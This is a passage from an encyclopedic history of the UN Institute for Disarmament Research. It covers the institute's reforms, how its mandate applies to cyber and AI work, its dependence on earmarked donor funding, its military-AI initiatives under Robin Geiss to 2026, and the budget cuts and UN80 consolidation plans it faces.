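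Dwan turned the proposals into a plan with 83 actions, which the Board reviewed. The plan included a move from single projects to multi-year programmes (United Nations, 2019). UNIDIR transferred its researchers to more flexible contracts run by the UN Office for Project Services. This increased costs, but the Office took over much of the paperwork. UNIDIR hired a communications officer in September 2018. By 2020 it had 31 full-time personnel, including researchers, and Dwan wrote that the team had doubled in three years.

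The Security and Technology Programme began in January 2019 and combined the cyber work with the research on autonomous weapons. Space, which UNIDIR had counted among its emerging issues, moved to the programme on weapons of mass destruction. Also in January, UNIDIR opened the Cyber Policy Portal, which grew out of *The Cyber Index* and gives a short profile of every member state's cyber policy. By mid-April, 4,700 people from 143 states had used it. The first Innovations Dialogue, a yearly seminar that the Assembly had requested in resolution 73/32, was planned for August 2019 on digital technologies and international security. UNIDIR intended the seminar for technologies not yet on any formal disarmament agenda.

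### Whether the mandate covers this work

The 1978 Final Document, on which UNIDIR must base its work, puts nuclear disarmament first, and the states that adopted it were thinking of warheads, missiles and armies. On a strict reading, software is hardly an armament, since inspectors cannot count it or watch it being destroyed. Much of cyber diplomacy concerns how states should behave and may involve nothing that can be disarmed.

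The statute is wider than that. Article I covers disarmament "and related problems, particularly international security issues", and UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course, August 2020* (2020) still defines the institute's research in those terms. Cyber operations fit this clause because the First Committee had discussed them as an international security issue since 1998. Autonomous weapons fit more clearly, because they are weapons and states were discussing them under an arms control treaty. The primers therefore served the mandate's third aim, which is to support current negotiations and wider disarmament efforts with factual studies. The portal served the first two aims, which are more complete data and informed participation by all states.

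The Innovations Dialogue depends most on the fourth aim, forward-looking research that might lead to new negotiations. UNIDIR had already drawn on this clause before Dwan arrived, in a research agenda written under Sareva. One priority was "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. UNIDIR promised forward-looking research on it that would give "general insight into the problems involved" and stimulate new initiatives, a promise that follows the statute almost word for word.

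UNIDIR's Board approved the research agenda, and the General Assembly itself requested the Innovations Dialogue. UNIDIR kept working on nuclear weapons as it studied newer technologies. For 2017 and early 2018 it described seven nuclear projects, ten on conventional arms and five on cyber and autonomous systems. In 2019 conventional arms was still its largest programme.

The mandate covers the work, but a clause broad enough to include cyber policy hardly helps UNIDIR decide which security problems to leave alone. In practice, the Board approved a list of subjects, and what UNIDIR studied then depended largely on which of them donors would fund.

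### Earmarked money and independence

Donors earmarked 82 per cent of UNIDIR's resources in 2017 and nearly 85 per cent of its voluntary funding in 2018. Only 10 per cent of the 2018 contributions went to the institute's general operating budget.

In a resolution adopted after 2020, the UN General Assembly urged donors to leave their contributions unearmarked, or earmark them only softly, to protect UNIDIR's "viability, independence, impartiality" and the long-term quality of its work. Guterres had similarly argued in 2018 that the Director should be paid from the UN regular budget so that the Director's independence would not depend on grants.

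UNIDIR's accounts show that Germany provided 48 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2016 and 42 per cent in 2017, so a change in German priorities could have removed a large part of the programme. UNIDIR also could not freely move savings from one subject to another. When it altered a project and spent less than planned, it had to refund the donor, and such refunds came to $101,078 in 2018. The 2020 brochure lists Microsoft among the donors, at a time when UNIDIR was studying the responsibilities of private companies in cyberspace. UNIDIR's reports from these years mention no donor who changed a study's findings, though an institute would be unlikely to report one. The more obvious risk was that subjects without a sponsor would not be studied.

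The case for project money is that it keeps UNIDIR small and alert. Sareva told the First Committee that the institute was "constantly held accountable" because it was only as attractive to funders as its most recent work. He counted this among its strengths. As in the 1990s, short project contracts also let it take up new subjects quickly. UNIDIR's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) describes the institute as lean and agile, with a start-up mentality, though it does not credit earmarking for this.

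Some states wanted to go further and have UNIDIR cut costs by relying on partner institutes. Sareva objected that UNIDIR could become an office "rubber-stamping" the work of national research centres. He added that it had access within the UN that those centres lacked, and that delegations expected free advice from its staff, which a smaller office could not give.

The record supports Sareva's critics on speed more than he allowed. UNIDIR did have a project on autonomous weapons under way before the formal talks began. But in February 2018 the Conference on Disarmament set up five subsidiary bodies and asked UNIDIR for briefings and papers for all of them. No donor had paid for that work, so the staff had to do it with existing resources. Requests for advice in 2016 had also far exceeded the institute's capacity, and it answered most of them at a loss. Earmarked money lets UNIDIR move quickly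 when a donor already wants the work, but it is much less useful when a small delegation needs help and has no budget. The aim of informed participation was meant to serve states with such delegations.

### Resolution 75/82

The Assembly returned to UNIDIR's finances in 2020, the institute's fortieth year and the last of Dwan's term. In resolution 75/82 it recognized the importance, timeliness and quality of the institute's work. UNIDIR's subvention then increased, and UNIDIR (2023) reported that the subvention was paying for regional briefings and three events outside the OECD, as Guterres had proposed in 2018. The UN also reduced the institute's rent at the Palais des Nations, the UN headquarters in Geneva, and charges it only enough to cover operational expenses. The Assembly later asked the Secretary-General to keep that rate.

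After fifteen years of recommendations, states had accepted that dues should cover somewhat more of the institute's costs. They did not change how they gave the rest of the money, and three years later UNIDIR still described the decline in unearmarked funding as a risk.

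## Military AI, record income and cuts, 2021 to 2026

Robin Geiss, a German scholar of international law, became Director in April 2021. He still held the post on 20 October 2026, when he briefed journalists in New York on the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). UNIDIR grew from 31 full-time personnel in the year before he arrived to 81 by mid-2026, by which time AI had become one of its main subjects.

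### AI becomes a main line of work

Under Dwan, UNIDIR's work on AI consisted mainly of primers for the talks on autonomous weapons. Armed forces now also use AI to analyse intelligence, identify targets and run cyber operations. Much of this use falls outside those talks, because software that recommends a target to an officer is not itself a weapon.

Governments have discussed the wider subject at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. UNIDIR claims a "key role" in the first two and ran regional consultations connected with them. Before the third, it held consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and at the summit it presented a proposed framework for companies that make military AI. All three host governments fund UNIDIR.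 They gave a total of $1.62 million in 2025, when Spain contributed after giving nothing in 2024. The accounts do not link this money to the summits.

In 2024 UNIDIR set up the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which brings in companies, academics and civil society groups. That year it also drafted guidelines to help states develop, carry out and review a national strategy on AI in security and defence. Its AI Policy Portal, which works much like the older Cyber Policy Portal, maps states' policies and uses AI to translate the documents into all the official UN languages. UNIDIR counted nearly 140,000 views of the two portals by 26,000 users in 2024, and 60,000 views by 55,000 users in 2025. Because users rose while views fell, it is hard to tell whether the portals became more useful. A new fellowship trained 31 women diplomats in AI policy in 2024, and the next round drew more than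 250 applications from 90 states.

The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics took place in Geneva in March 2025. More than 500 people attended over two days and another 6,000 followed online, making it UNIDIR's best-attended event. Attendance at all UNIDIR events doubled from about 10,500 in 2024 to 21,000 in 2025. UNIDIR presents this as a sign of growing demand, but the conference alone accounts for more than half of the increase. The timing was also useful because the Secretary-General had asked for views on military AI before a First Committee debate, and participants could work on their responses in Geneva.

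UNIDIR also briefed the Security Council twice in 2024 and twice in 2025. In 2025 it spoke at a debate on maritime security and gave a briefing on AI at an "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal gathering of Council members that takes no decisions. In 2024 UNIDIR recommended that the Council include cyberthreats in its mandates, and it notes that soon afterwards a resolution on the safety of humanitarian and UN staff mentioned such threats. UNIDIR may have influenced the resolution, but it offers no evidence that the Council was following its advice.

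In late 2025 UNIDIR launched its Strategic Framework 2026–2030, with three core areas: arms control and disarmament, conflict prevention, and the governance of emerging technologies. Staffing had also shifted towards technology. In 2025 the Security and Technology Programme, which covers both AI and cyber operations, had 20.5 of UNIDIR's 77 posts. It had overtaken the conventional arms programme, which was the largest in 2019 and now had 15.5. The programme on weapons of mass destruction had 10 posts, and a project on a Middle East free of such weapons had another 5.

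### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026 UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security to house all its AI work. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss argued that many groups were working on AI governance but seldom connected with one another. He saw the goal as better coordination, not a single set of rules. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the Security and Technology Programme, said that most forums on AI deal with economic growth, human rights or digital policy and leave out war. He wanted the Centre to bring in methods for testing AI and managing its risks from outside the security field, where the most advanced ones are often developed. The Centre's research priorities include agentic AI, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

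Much of the Centre's work predated it. By November, UNIDIR (2026) listed the conference, the round table, the industry framework and the portal under the Centre's name. UNIDIR calls the Centre permanent, but the UN regular budget supports only two posts in the whole institute, so the Centre will last only as long as donors pay for it.

UNIDIR planned to open a new forum within the Centre on 22 October. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), a reprinted UN News story, lists three tasks for it:

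- to develop the framework for companies;
- to write a lexicon of AI security, because governments and engineers use words such as "autonomy" and "safety" in different senses;
- to address the misuse of AI by armed groups that are not states.

Geiss called the initiative the first and only forum of its kind in the UN system, although UNIDIR had described its round table in nearly the same terms two years earlier. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report from his briefing, described him as "vague on exactly what the initiative will do".

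### What only states can do

UNIDIR can study a problem, train the officials who deal with it and bring rival governments together to discuss it, but it has no power to bind governments or companies. Geiss argues that design and development choices determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate within international law. If so, good guidance at that stage could prevent faults that an army would struggle to correct later. But UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless a government writes the same requirements into law or into its purchasing contracts.

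Similarly, only states can negotiate the binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons that the Secretary-General has repeatedly called for. They have barely started on military AI more broadly, holding their first informal exchanges at the UN in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these talks as a possible but difficult route to a permanent forum, because so many separate initiatives exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. UNIDIR launched its Centre on the last evening of the talks and held its second AI conference directly afterwards, to link the two discussions.

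The large powers may prefer to deal with each other directly. Yang (2026) reported in July, in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, that the head of UNIDIR wanted pragmatic dialogue on AI in warfare. In September the United States proposed a mechanism for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Geiss cited the proposal as a sign that concern about AI now crosses political blocs. Such a mechanism could reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would give other states no say.

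UNIDIR's trustees considered the same problem in their other role, as the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), they expect confidence-building measures for new technologies to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term. These could include voluntary declarations, incident notices and common testing standards. Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR briefed them on the options for military AI.

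### A record year and the loss of American money

UNIDIR's income rose from $12.9 million in 2023 to $14.3 million in 2024, the highest in its history, with a record 46 donors. In 2025 income fell to $12.7 million and the number of donors to 44. UNIDIR now counts each instalment of a multi-year pledge in the year for which the donor intends it, so these pledges did not inflate the 2024 figure as they had the figure for 2018.

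| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $1,380,000 | $2,026,000 |
| Germany | $3,423,000 | $1,967,000 |
| Switzerland | $791,000 | $953,000 |
| Norway | $935,000 | $930,000 |
| Italy | $100,000 | $920,000 |
| Canada | $948,000 | $752,000 |
| Spain | none | $596,000 |
| Netherlands | $575,000 | $575,000 |
| South Korea | $470,000 | $453,000 |
| United Kingdom | $873,000 | $388,000 |
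| Microsoft | $215,000 | $250,000 |
| France | $311,000 | $201,000 |
| United States | $1,796,000 | $150,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| All voluntary contributions, after refunds | $12,701,000 | $11,067,000 |

The United States froze its funding in early 2025, which immediately affected six staff positions. UNIDIR refunded the United States $299,830 that year, about twice what the country contributed. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States together gave about $3.6 million less in 2025 than in 2024. Increases from Italy, Spain and the European Union replaced about $2.1 million of that.

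The worst-affected project was a database of how the 187 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention carry out their obligations. According to United Nations records, which do not name the donor, the project had to return almost $1.4 million to its original donor. Total refunds in the 2025 accounts come to only $303,023, nearly all of it to the United States, so most of the $1.4 million was probably money for later years. The database lost its funding even though it had users in more than 190 countries.

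UNIDIR emphasizes that all five permanent members of the Security Council have funded it four years in a row. That helps it to invite officials from all five, but the sums are small. In 2025 the five provided about 8 per cent of voluntary contributions, down from 24 per cent in 2024, while the European Union and Germany together provided about 36 per cent. ABC News reported Geiss as saying that the AI Centre had received money from all five, but the published accounts confirm this only for UNIDIR as a whole. The number of donors is a poor guide to income, since the 44 donors include Cameroon, which gave $620, and Sri Lanka, which gave $626.

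Donors loosened their conditions somewhat in 2025. They tied 44 per cent of their money tightly to projects, down from 59 per cent in 2024, and 49 per cent more loosely to programmes. The remaining 7 per cent, or $909,856, was unearmarked, up from 5 per cent. This was more than the regular budget subvention but small compared with the institute's spending of $13.6 million.

UNIDIR could spend more than it received because it had money left from earlier years. It still froze new positions, limited travel to essential trips and left the post of Deputy Director vacant. It later moved some staff to cheaper cities, which saves more than $100,000 a year. As in the 1990s, a weaker dollar made Geneva more expensive, this time for researchers paid in dollars. Rent also rose, from $60,000 to $130,000 a year. The UN still charges UNIDIR only for operating expenses, but the UN's Geneva office now puts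 these at 52 per cent of the full rate instead of 36 per cent.

UNIDIR's income recovered faster in 2026 than it had expected. In 2025 it had forecast $5.7 million for the whole of 2026, but by the middle of the year it had received $13.2 million from 36 donors, compared with $7.8 million from 21 donors at the same stage in 2025. The European Union ($3.2 million) and the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva ($1.2 million) supplied half of the voluntary money in the first quarter. UNIDIR was able to give its contract researchers a 5 per cent raise. Like the 2026 forecast, its forecast of a $4.2 million deficit for 2027 rests on cautious assumptions and may prove too pessimistic.

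### Microsoft and private donors

In 2025 Microsoft gave $250,000, more than any permanent member of the Security Council except the United Kingdom. UNIDIR had been looking for private donors to broaden its income, as the Board recommended. In 2024 the number of private and other non-state donors rose from two to nine. Together they provided only about 2 per cent of donor revenue, about three-quarters of it from Microsoft.

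The statute treats companies like any other donor, but UNIDIR also applies its own "guiding principles", which it had revised by 2024, to private donors. Its annual report mentions these principles but does not explain what they require.

The details matter more now that UNIDIR is writing guidelines for the AI industry. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing to armed forces, helps to fund an institute whose guidelines could apply to its own products. Its contribution of about 2 per cent is unlikely to give it much influence, and there is no sign that it has sought any. UNIDIR also has good reason to consult companies, because they are likely to ignore guidelines they consider unworkable. It already publishes what Microsoft pays. If it also published the companies' comments on the draft framework, outsiders could judge whether the companies had weakened it.

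### Five more posts and a smaller subvention

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/73 by consensus, inviting the Secretary-General to assess UNIDIR's financial needs and make any necessary budget recommendations. The Office for Disarmament Affairs carried out the assessment that winter and concluded that the regular budget should pay for five more posts: the Deputy Director, the head of communications and partnerships, and the heads of the programmes on weapons of mass destruction, technology and conventional arms. These would complete the "irreducible core" of staff that UNIDIR had sought for a decade.

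The subvention for 2025 was $786,442. UNIDIR spent $400,626 of it on the Director's post and $317,956 on the Executive Officer's. Most of the rest paid for the regional briefings and the events outside the OECD. The five extra posts would have added about $1.3 million a year. Even with that increase, the subvention would have been far below the statute's ceiling, since the 2025 amount equalled only about 7 per cent of that year's voluntary contributions.

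The UN's finances were worsening, however, and it was cutting much of its budget by 20 per cent. UNIDIR argued for an exemption, but the revised UN budget for 2026 includes the cut, according to the United Nations. This reduces the subvention to about $629,000, some $90,000 less than the two salaries cost in 2025, and leaves nothing for the briefings and events. These can continue only if donors make up the difference.

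Geiss suggested that 2026 was a bad time to ask for the additional $1.3 million, and the trustees agreed. They advised that forthcoming reports by UN oversight bodies should mention the assessment's favourable result, so that UNIDIR could return to the request later.

### UN80 and the Office for Disarmament Affairs

Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative in 2025 to cut costs and reorganize the United Nations. That September he proposed that UNIDIR "would be consolidated into the Office for Disarmament Affairs", with full respect for the independence of its research. Taken literally, this would end UNIDIR as a separate institution and conflict with the autonomy its statute guarantees. Only the General Assembly can change the statute.

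A more modest plan followed. In January 2026 the Office and UNIDIR formed a joint task force, and in June Geiss and Izumi Nakamitsu, the High Representative who heads the Office, presented the task force's recommendations to the trustees. The two bodies would remain distinct, but they would coordinate their planning of research and policy work, make their operational support more efficient and strengthen their external communications. They would begin with coordination, try pilot projects and synchronize their planning more closely in 2026 and 2027, and move towards "a more integrated model" from 2028. Geiss and Nakamitsu said all this was possible under the existing statute.

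In January the trustees welcomed closer alignment but insisted on UNIDIR's autonomy. In June they discussed the risks again and endorsed the recommendations as "a practical and feasible way forward". The task force would then report the recommendations to the UN80 secretariat.

Sharing administrative services would probably have little effect on what UNIDIR studies, but planning research jointly could have more. The Office serves the Secretary-General and the disarmament bodies in which states negotiate, so it has reason to favour topics that help with current business and avoid those that embarrass governments. UNIDIR's mandate also requires long-term research on questions that states may not yet want to discuss. The statute gives the Board the final decision on the research programme, but the plan does not explain how that power would work in the integrated model after 2028.
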